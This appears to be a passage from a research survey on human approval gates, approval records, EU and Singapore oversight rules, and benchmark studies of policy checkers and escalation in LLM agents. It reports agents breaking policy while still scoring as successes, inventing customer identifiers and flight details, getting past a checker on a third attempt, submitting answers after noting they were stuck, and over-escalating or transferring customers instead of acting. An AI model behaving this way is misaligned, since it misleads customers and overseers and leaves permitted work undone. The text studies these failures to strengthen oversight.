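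SARC's example gives the manager 600 seconds, which is short for a decision about 60,000 euros. The reason for a limit depends on whether the action has already happened. If the auditor finds a doubtful payment after it was made, the company may have only minutes to recall it. If the gate is still holding the order, the limit depends on how long the order can wait before the delay does damage, for example because a price offer expires. For office furniture, that could be a week.

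A program that simply pauses may be shut down during a week-long wait, because servers restart and companies install new versions. The usual solution is durable waiting, where the system saves its progress to permanent storage, stops running, and continues from the saved point when the answer arrives.

Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a function called "waitForApproval", which can hold a task for months or longer while it awaits approval, without keeping an agent running. In the guide's expense example, the system checks that the amount is valid, reports that it is waiting, and allows seven days for an answer. In another example, the system sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24 hours if nobody has responded. Passing a request on is often better than denying it, as long as there is still time and the manager isn't the person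 who failed to answer.

The program has to handle the result of the wait correctly when it resumes. In the guide's example of timeout handling, the function returns nothing when the time runs out, and the code checks for this and stops. The guide's basic example goes straight to processing the expense without this check. If an expired wait does return nothing there, a developer who copied only that example could accidentally build a fail-open approval, in which the system pays an expense that nobody approved.

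### Decisions that get lost

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether approvals and refusals take effect. They ran the same task twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal, and checked the resulting records instead of trusting the agent's report. A system passes if refused actions don't happen and approved ones do.

Across three language models and 300 pairs of runs, no refused action went through, and the agents completed 293 of the 300 approved tasks. In some of the other seven, the agent asked again about something the person had already approved. In others, it stopped to report a price difference, which may well be right.

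The software around the models was less reliable. CrewAI, a framework for building multi-agent systems, failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed after a pause. It had saved the approval and the business records but no longer listed the approved step as pending. None of the 672 refused actions ran. When Deng and colleagues fixed the tracking of pending steps in a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran. The 50% failure rate reflects the workflows they chose to test, many of them variations on the same few dozen tasks, so it is not an estimate for CrewAI users in general.

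Google's Agent Development Kit had a different fault. When an agent asked a person to approve two cancellations at once and both approvals came back in a single message, the system carried out only one cancellation. It carried out both when the approvals arrived separately.

These failures are safe in that nothing forbidden happened. But an approved cancellation that never runs can cost as much as an unapproved order, and the manager has no reason to check because the screen shows the request as approved.

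Deng and colleagues also found refusals that had no effect. They examined public workflow templates for n8n, a tool for connecting business software, and obtained comparable results for 59. In four, the protected action still happened after the person clicked "Reject". Three of these did not use the answer, and went on to send a customer a reply, queue a video for production or publish a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the record. All four had an approval step in the right place, so checking the diagram would not have revealed the fault. Four of 59 is about 7%, though the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 16%, and shared templates may be less polished than a company's own workflows.

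The test is cheap to copy. A company can refuse one harmless order in a test environment and see whether it goes out.

### What an approval has to cover

Suppose the manager approves the furniture order at 10:00 and the payment agent sends it at 10:20. By then, the agent may have changed the supplier or the price, or someone may have changed the rules. A log entry that the manager approved "the furniture order" doesn't show whether the approval covers the order the agent is about to send.

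Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose that the system store each approval as a structured record and check it immediately before the action. The record goes into a ledger that programs can add to but not alter. A small program called a commit adapter compares the record with the pending order and sends the order only if they match. An approval has to cover four things:

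- **The exact action.** The record contains a hash of the order, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order in any way. If the manager edits the order, the record has separate hashes for the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.
- **The evidence.** The ledger keeps a copy of what the manager saw, such as the quotes and the remaining budget, along with the version of the software that displayed it. A later auditor can then see whether the manager had the facts.
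- **The policy version.** The system fixes the version of the rules when the job starts, and the approval must come from the same version.
- **The path to execution.** Different routes through a workflow may need different approvals. For example, a repeat order might need only the department head, while a first order from a new supplier needs a purchasing manager. The adapter checks the route the job actually took, which it learns from the system that ran the steps and not from the language model.

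Like any check, the adapter works only if nothing can bypass it, so Bindschaedler and colleagues require that only the adapter hold the login for the ordering system. They acknowledge that their design doesn't enforce this condition, and that popular coding agents usually run commands with access to the user's own logins.

If the supplier's system doesn't respond after the approval, the adapter sends the order again with a code derived from the approval record, so that the supplier can recognise a duplicate. This prevents a double order only if the supplier's system checks for such codes.

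The four conditions compare the order with stored records, not with the actual situation at twenty past ten. In one test by Deng and colleagues, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then reduced the balance, and the transfer still went ahead in all four approved runs. A hash of the transfer would not have caught this, because the transfer had not changed. A company needs to recheck such conditions at the last moment, as in Liu and colleagues' version comparison in the previous section. It should also decide in advance whether a change sends the order back to the manager or cancels it.

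### Using an old approval again

The system could also save work by applying a stored approval to a later, identical case. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this if the policy version is the same, the relevant details match exactly after trivial differences such as line endings are removed, and the original reviewer still has the necessary authority. The system then writes a new record that refers to the old one.

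The test of this idea used 271,035 past decisions from three public datasets. The "disagreement" column below is the share of skipped reviews where the person had decided differently from the reused answer.

| Work under review | Reviews that reuse could skip | Disagreement among skipped reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes written by agents | 0.9% | about 4% |
| Machine translations for Wikipedia | 16.8% | about 32% |
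| Suggestions to writers | 72.0% | about 38% |

Past decisions could rarely be reused for code, because the same change seldom comes up twice. They could often be reused for writing suggestions, but people frequently made different choices about the same text and prompt. Either the stored details left out something that mattered or people are inconsistent, and either way one approval is a poor guide to the next. Reuse might work better for a purchasing company's repeat orders of printer paper, but the company should first measure how often people decide differently on the same order.

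A rule that skipped review for short, supposedly low-risk translations did even worse. People had decided differently in about 63% of the extra cases it let through. An advantage of the design is that its records made it easy to trace the problem to that rule.

The rest of the evidence is limited. The program that checks whether every route has the right approval gave the correct answer on all 999 artificial workflows, some with deliberate faults, but its developers also wrote the workflows. Nobody has yet compared the design with an ordinary approval process in a working company. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out decisions that need several approvers, and point out that a valid record doesn't make the decision a good one.

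### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

SARC's example cites Article 14 as the source of its approval threshold. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the measures for overseeing a high-risk AI system to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, which develops the system, must build these measures in or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

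The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

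An approval step covers only part of this list. It lets the manager refuse an order, but a manager who sees only orders above 50,000 euros cannot notice anything strange in the smaller ones. A company would also need monitoring and a way to stop all the agents at once. Stopping safely partway through a purchase might require cancelling steps that have already run.

The right to override applies to the system's output. A manager who disagrees with the system can set its output aside and buy the desks by hand, subject to the company's ordinary rules. This right doesn't require letting the manager waive a hard constraint.

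Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the clause on over-reliance, argues that the Act places too much of the duty on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty of awareness. The point about context matters for review queues because the deployer decides how many requests each reviewer handles.

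Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that fall under the EU product legislation in Annex I. Most systems already in use on those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

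Annex III does not list ordinary purchasing, so the example company would probably not have to follow Article 14. It would hold large orders for a manager to review because that makes business sense.

### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, addressed agents more directly in July 2026, when it published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It developed the framework with banks and financial technology companies. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is meant for agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

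SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision by an agent and its execution. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), no action should run until the system has declared, authorised and assessed it. The framework also covers the records an institution should keep for review and for correcting unintended outcomes. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) adds that the framework defines how human oversight is activated.

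This is close to the design Besanson describes, but it is voluntary. Baker McKenzie stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it doesn't indicate what future guidance will contain. A bank in Singapore could therefore ignore SAFR, although under the regulator's separate guidelines on AI risk, as Pan describes them, financial institutions should match their controls to the risk. IMDA's guidance goes beyond checkpoints and calls for regular audits of the human oversight itself.

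## Benchmark experiments on constraint checkers

Researchers use benchmarks to study what a language model does after a checker blocks an action, and how much useful work it still finishes, because formal results establish only which actions the checker will block. Much of the evidence on constraint checkers comes from one family of benchmarks, called tau-bench.

### How tau-bench works

In tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024, the agent works in customer service for an airline or an online shop. It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. Another language model plays the customer, following a script and revealing its contents gradually. In one retail script, the customer wants a refund paid to a PayPal account and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card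 on file.

There are 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. After each conversation, a program compares the database with the state that an annotator marked as correct, and the agent succeeds if they match. A 2025 successor, tau²-bench, keeps both businesses and adds tasks in which the customer can also operate tools. Its current airline tasks correct labelling errors in the earlier release.

Those errors matter for tests of checkers. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports "correct" answers in the original benchmark that break its own policy. In one airline task, the expected answer pays a customer 150 dollars for a delayed flight, but the policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. An agent that follows the policy fails the task, so a checker that enforces the policy lowers the score.

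### Successes that hide a violation

An agent can also break a rule and still leave the database in the right state. Suppose the payment agent orders desks for 60,000 euros without asking the manager, who would have approved the order. The final record is the same as if the agent had asked, so a test that checks only the record counts the run as a success.

To separate the two cases, let *R*ᵢ be 1 if task *i* ends in the right state and 0 otherwise, and let *V*ᵢ be 1 if the agent broke any rule during the task. Over *n* tasks, the safe success rate is

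(1/*n*) Σ *R*ᵢ(1 − *V*ᵢ),

and the unsafe success rate is the ordinary success rate minus this.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured the difference for three models on the original tau-bench. GPT-5 was the judge and read every conversation alongside the policy. A success counted as clean only if the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

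| Model | Retail success | Clean retail success | Airline success | Clean airline success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes contained at least one hidden violation. The ranking also changed. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking on the ordinary score but did much worse on the strict one. The judge seems reliable enough for this purpose, because Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% for each model.

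However, a constraint checker could not have prevented most of these violations. In the airline cases reviewed, only 24% to 35% of errors, depending on the model, were actions that breached policy. Many of the rest were false statements, such as invented flight details or rules. A checker placed in front of the tools does not receive the agent's messages to the customer.

### A language model as the checker

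The least encouraging results on checkers come from a model-based one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 2,970 tau-bench conversations with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three designs:

- In the plain design, the model's tool calls ran immediately.
- In the second, the model first planned, then proposed an action, then checked the proposal for general errors. The same model played all three roles with different prompts.
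- The third was the same, except that the checking prompt also contained the company's policy rules.

Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the safe success rate.

| Agent | No checker | Checker without policy rules | Checker with policy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0.0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0.0% | 20.0% / 0.0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
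| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet safe success stayed below 5% in all but one setting. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, summarises this as enforcement reducing safe success, but the table doesn't support that. Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a checker, and with one it rose from 1 conversation in 150 to 7 or 8 for GLM-4-9B in the airline tasks.

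So many interceptions produced so little safe success partly because a single missed violation makes a whole conversation count as unsafe. Another reason is that the scoring penalised a kind of call that the checker was told to approve. In one run without a checker, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent went on to get full marks. Sah and colleagues count an invented identifier as a violation, and nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations were of this kind. But the checker's prompt told it to approve every search for a customer, because agents need these searches to establish who the customer is.

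Ordinary code could close much of this gap. Sah and colleagues suggest a gate that rejects any identifier not already present in the session, but they didn't test it.

The paper's explanation is that agents recover badly after a block, but the evidence for this is mixed. Across the two designs with a checker, conversations with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, only slightly more than the 18.7% for those with a rejection but no tool error. The rate fell to 7.7% when both occurred. The finding that GPT-OSS-20B agents almost never recover from a safety rejection in retail is based on three cases.

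Agents could also override the checker. An agent had three attempts per turn, and if the checker rejected all three, the last one went through anyway. This would be unacceptable if the checker guarded a payment tool, but it made little difference in this experiment because agents reached a third rejection in only 28 conversations. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results as if a third rejection ended the conversation, the number of successes fell by one.

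The designs with a checker used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. This increase is the "tax" in the paper's title, though part of it came from the planning step rather than the checking.

### Four gates written in code

*Reason Less, Verify More* tested deterministic checks on the airline tasks of tau²-bench and found that they made the results much better. Since the airline's tools don't enforce its policy, a forbidden change produces no error message. In 78% of the GPT-4o-mini agent's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

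The four gates read the database before a change and block it if it breaks a rule. One blocks cancellations that aren't allowed because of the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments. The others check baggage charges, prevent changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before changing it. The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave a gain of 12.3 points. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

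Blocking actions helps an agent finish its work because of how the tasks are graded. If the correct outcome is that a booking stays as it is, a forbidden cancellation permanently fails the task, while a blocked one leaves the agent time to explain the policy. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. The gate looked up the facts in the database, so the customer's story did not affect it.

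Most of the improvement came in the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 was within the margin of error. This pattern is good evidence that the gates caused the improvement.

The gates were far from equally good, as an audit of their blocks against the correct solutions shows.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks |
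|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The study attributes nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. It was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate, but removing it from a slightly larger set of gates lowered the rate by only two points, so each gate's exact contribution is uncertain. The baggage gate was deterministic but nearly always wrong. Its failure is an example of the rule-writing errors that no proof about a checker can rule out.

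Two further experiments tested the limits of the method. In retail, the tools already refuse many forbidden changes, which leaves few for extra gates to block. On eight retail tasks, successes fell from 40 of 64 runs without the gates to 37 of 64 with them. The difference could be chance, and it came largely from a bug that made one gate block corrected requests. On BFCL, a general test of tool use, a gate that checked whether the requested tools existed blocked nothing in 200 tasks.

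A stronger model, GPT-5.2, still attempted forbidden changes in the airline tasks. The gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this is only suggestive because the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and the experiment was not repeated. The gates worsened results on three tasks.

The study has other limits. Its gates fail open, which avoids accidental blocks in an experiment but would be a poor way to protect payments. The researchers wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and they didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have helped as much. The gain also depended heavily on the choice of tasks, and was 30 points instead of 12 on eight tasks picked because they provoke this kind of violation.

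### Showing a blocked agent what to do next

A gate can stop a wrong action and still leave the agent stuck. In one of the airline tasks, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly ran into the same block and failed all five attempts. Two other systems try to prevent this by steering the agent towards a permitted action.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces rules about the sequence of actions. Under one rule, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up the customer successfully and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C translates the rules and the history of the run into logical formulas. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests whether the run could still satisfy the rules after the proposed call. If not, Agent-C rejects the call.

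With an open model, Agent-C can interrupt the writing of a tool call, return to the word or value that caused the problem, and have the model choose again. Commercial models don't give outsiders that much access, so Agent-C requests a new call instead. If the model finds no acceptable call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C substitutes an error message that changes nothing. An agent cannot get past this checker by persisting, whereas it could in the Verifier Tax experiment.

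Kamath and colleagues made the most direct comparison of different kinds of checker, testing several guards on the same model and tasks. These are the results for the open model Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks.

| Guard | Conversations with no violation | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a small language model as judge | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec, a monitor with coded rules | 84.1% | 37.4% |
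| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

The judging model prevented many violations but also blocked much legitimate work. Both coded guards improved both safety and task completion. Agent-C did not score highest in every test. In the airline tasks with the same model, AgentSpec reached 38.7% safe success, compared with 35.8% for Agent-C.

Agent-C helped stronger models less because they broke fewer rules to begin with. It raised safe success by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Agent-C made a larger difference when the customer was trying to obtain something forbidden, which Kamath and colleagues tested with 17 tasks for each business. In retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of 17 tasks (29.4%) without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

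*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the other system, in which a model first writes a plan as a set of steps with conditions, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise refuse". An automatic verifier then tries to prove that every path through the plan obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the planner is given the reason and tries again, up to eight times. The planner can also reuse tested plans for standard jobs such as refunds, which makes new plans shorter and easier to prove.

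The agent may still depart from the plan, so a monitor written in ordinary code checks every tool call. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent sees which steps of the plan remain. On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria had no violations of its rules. The table gives its safe success rates on tau²-bench, with the same models' rates without a guard in brackets.

| Model | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
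| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (34.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (28.0%) | 45.6% (34.2%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (52.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) |

The gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in retail is very large, but much of it has little to do with safety. Without a guard, the model often collected all the facts and then transferred the customer to a human instead of acting. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. When the plan specified which change to make, the model made it every time.

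The unguarded score also looks low. In experiments by Kamath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, reached 76.5% safe success in retail without a guard. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the two teams used different benchmark versions, simulated customers and rules. But Soteria's advantage would probably shrink against a baseline that performed as well as Sonnet did.

He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks for two of the models. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unproven plan alone gave 44% safe success. The verifier raised this to 46%, reusable plans to 50%, and the monitor to 60%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the monitor accounted for most of the improvement, from 38% to 62%. The formal proof of the plan therefore seems to add less than the monitor's simple check before each call.

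Single-run results also somewhat overstate Soteria's performance. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of three planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still let through about four violations per run of 50 tasks, while Soteria let through none. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from 32 cents without a guard to 80 cents with Soteria.

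### What a score of 100% means

Soteria's perfect compliance score measures only compliance with the formulas it enforces. He and colleagues translated the written policies into 98 formulas, which took a few hours per benchmark, and used the same formulas to count violations. A monitor that enforces them will therefore score 100% if it works properly. The score doesn't show whether a rule was translated wrongly or left out. He and colleagues found and corrected some errors of both kinds while auditing their results, which improved the formulas but also means that the tests helped shape them.

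Agent-C's perfect score likewise agrees with its correctness theorem, but the theorem assumes that nothing else changes the database while Agent-C is checking a call. Two purchasing agents that draw on one budget would violate this assumption, as in the earlier example of simultaneous orders.

Besanson's simulation of SARC, run with 50 random seeds, is more informative than a perfect score because it also included faulty checks, and violations increased as the checks' errors did. The baggage gate suggests that such errors can be frequent even when researchers write a rule for a small, well-documented airline.

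Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of both the Verifier Tax result and the 100% compliance results as very low, the lowest grade on their scale. They found no independent replication, and each finding rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. The rating for 100% compliance covers Agent-C and AgentSpec but not Soteria, whose tests also come from its own developers.

### Why the results differ

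All these teams used some version of the airline tasks, so their results are roughly comparable. The GPT-4o-mini figures are ordinary success rates, and the others are safe success rates.

| Study | Checker | Agent | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | Language model with policy rules | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *Reason Less, Verify More* | Four coded gates | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
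| Kamath and colleagues | Logic solver | Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Logic solver | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| He and colleagues | Verified plan and coded monitor | Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% | 88.0% |

The kind of checker explains part of the spread. A small model that checks its own proposals has the same weaknesses in both roles, while a coded gate looks up the booking date. However, in the experiments by He and colleagues, a model-based guard with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge was harmless but of little use, with safe success at 54% against 52% without a guard.

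Part of the difference also comes from what each study counts as a violation, since almost any checker can look useless under a strict enough definition or perfect under a narrow one. Sah and colleagues penalise every invented identifier, so hardly any conversation passes. *Reason Less, Verify More* checks only the final database, so an agent that skips a required confirmation but makes the right change still succeeds.

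What the agent can do after a block also matters. The systems with the largest gains over an unguarded agent either made the model choose another call immediately or showed it the remaining steps. Ray's small agent finished fewer tasks with a gate, which blocked 78% of its calls, than without one. But nobody has yet tested one coded gate with one model while varying only the help given after a block. *Reason Less, Verify More* notes that its gates return a reason with each refusal, and that this message may account for some of the improvement.

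Checkers also add less where the tools already enforce the rules, which varies by rule as well as by business. For example, the retail tools block an agent from cancelling an order that has already shipped, but allow it to open an order before identifying the customer. That would explain why extra retail gates did nothing in one study while Agent-C helped weaker models a great deal in another. A purchasing company should therefore test what its ordering software already rejects before writing new gates.

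Weaker models break more rules, so a checker has more violations to prevent, but they are also worse at finding another way to complete the task when an action is blocked. Stronger models need the checker less in ordinary conversations and make better use of any guidance they get. Claude Sonnet 4.5's results with dishonest customers suggest that a low violation rate in ordinary work does not justify removing the checker.

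### Old models and absent reviewers

None of the models in these experiments is current. GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B were small even for their time, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and newer versions have replaced GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the most recent models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, have successors. The findings about recovery are probably the most outdated, since they depend on how well a model replans. The audit of the coded gates' precision should stay accurate longer because the gates would block the same calls whichever model proposed them, although a different model would propose a different mix of calls.

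The experiments also measure only whether agents break rules and complete tasks, and no person reviews anything. tau-bench has a tool for transferring a customer to a human, but the program grades a transfer like any other action. In one conversation from the Verifier Tax experiment, the checker blocked a refund that the policy didn't allow. The agent explained the rule, and when the customer insisted, it made the transfer and received full marks, although no human took up the case.

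Cuadron and colleagues came closest to including a reviewer. Their safeguard describes each state-changing action in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it, which interrupts about one turn in six. Together with reminders of the rules and a tidier conversation history, it raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3-Thinking on airline tasks by 28% in relative terms. But the customer was another language model with a script stating what it wanted, which a manager deciding whether 60,000 euros is a sensible price for desks would not have.

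## Tests of whether models escalate when they should

An agent can also stop and ask a person when no checker has blocked it. It may notice something that no rule covers, such as a quote that contradicts the supplier's published prices. If models did this reliably, a company could let them decide when to call the manager. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether they do.

### How readily eight models ask

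DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose formula gives the point at which asking becomes better than acting, also measured when models actually start to ask. They tested eight models from four families on binary decisions drawn from four large records of human behaviour: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

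Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. The prompt included a signal of how reliable the prediction would be, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. Every model received the same signal, so differences in how often they escalated mostly reflect how cautious they are.

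DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model was equally likely to act or ask.

| Family | More willing to act | More willing to ask |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini, 53% | GPT-5-nano, 91% |
| Qwen3.5 | 9B, 56% | 397B, 81% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B, 85% | Mixtral 8x7B, above 100% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick, 92% | Llama 3.3 70B, above 100% |

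A figure above 100% means that, according to the line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. When an error costs four times as much as a review, the correct figure is 75%. GPT-5-mini would then act on many predictions that it should escalate, while Llama 3.3 70B would escalate almost everything. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model escalated more readily than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model escalated less readily. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore double the number of cases its managers review, or cut it to almost none, even if its rules stayed the same.

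DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated how accurate the models believed they were by removing the signal and finding which stated accuracy had produced the same rate of asking. This estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but the estimate was 38 points too low in one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one group of toxicity decisions. The individual gaps are approximate because the method infers beliefs from behaviour.

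### Stating the costs, and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how bad errors are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating, and also tried giving the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
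| Signal and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Signal and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Signal, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without costs are not an entirely fair test, because the right choice depends on a cost ratio that those prompts left out. When the prompt included the ratio, reasoning added about 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini still chose wrongly in about one case in eight, although the prompt contained all the information it needed.

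Fine-tuning (further training on example answers) worked much better. Qwen3.5-9B learned from the examples to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and check whether the result exceeded 1. The trained model scored between 98.3% and 100% on all four datasets, including the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

When the signal was missing, the model's score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% score overstates its ability, because almost any guess leads to the right choice at extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of four, where the guess matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, not much better than chance.

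So the training taught the model to use a reliability figure, but not to produce one. If the figure is available, ordinary code can make the same calculation. A lender could work out the figure from thousands of past decisions, but a company that buys office furniture once every few years has no such record and would have to rely on the model's estimate of its own accuracy.

### Noticing that something is missing

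*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask for help when they lack information. It used 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five necessary facts deliberately removed or made vague. One task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agents had a tool for asking a human, but a language model played the human and answered questions only if they concerned one of these facts.

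These are the results for the database tasks. An agent solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
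| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask for missing information. The drop in solved tasks exaggerates the problem, because an agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task and got no credit for resolving three out of four. The share of gaps an agent asked about is a fairer measure, but it was also low. The two GPT models mostly filled the gaps with confident guesses, while Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed the problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of the failures that a judging model classed as alignment failures, Claude had written in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway.

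Training helped here too, without anyone supplying a reliability figure. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question that addressed a gap, penalised irrelevant and repeated questions, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions on tasks held back from training and solved more of those tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. This is the best evidence that models can learn when to ask. But training and testing used the same kind of planted gap and the same simulated human, so it is uncertain how well the skill would transfer to a real purchasing department.

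### Asking too late, or not at all

An agent may recognise a problem only after it has acted. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but a single change in the other, such as a conflicting record, means that it should refuse or ask. An agent scores on a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

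The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at completing tasks was a poor predictor of skill at holding back, which is a reason not to assume that newer models have solved the problem. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight and reported a problem only after finding no suitable replacement. By then, a person could only try to repair the damage. A gate on the cancellation tool would have held the cancellation before the customer lost their seat.

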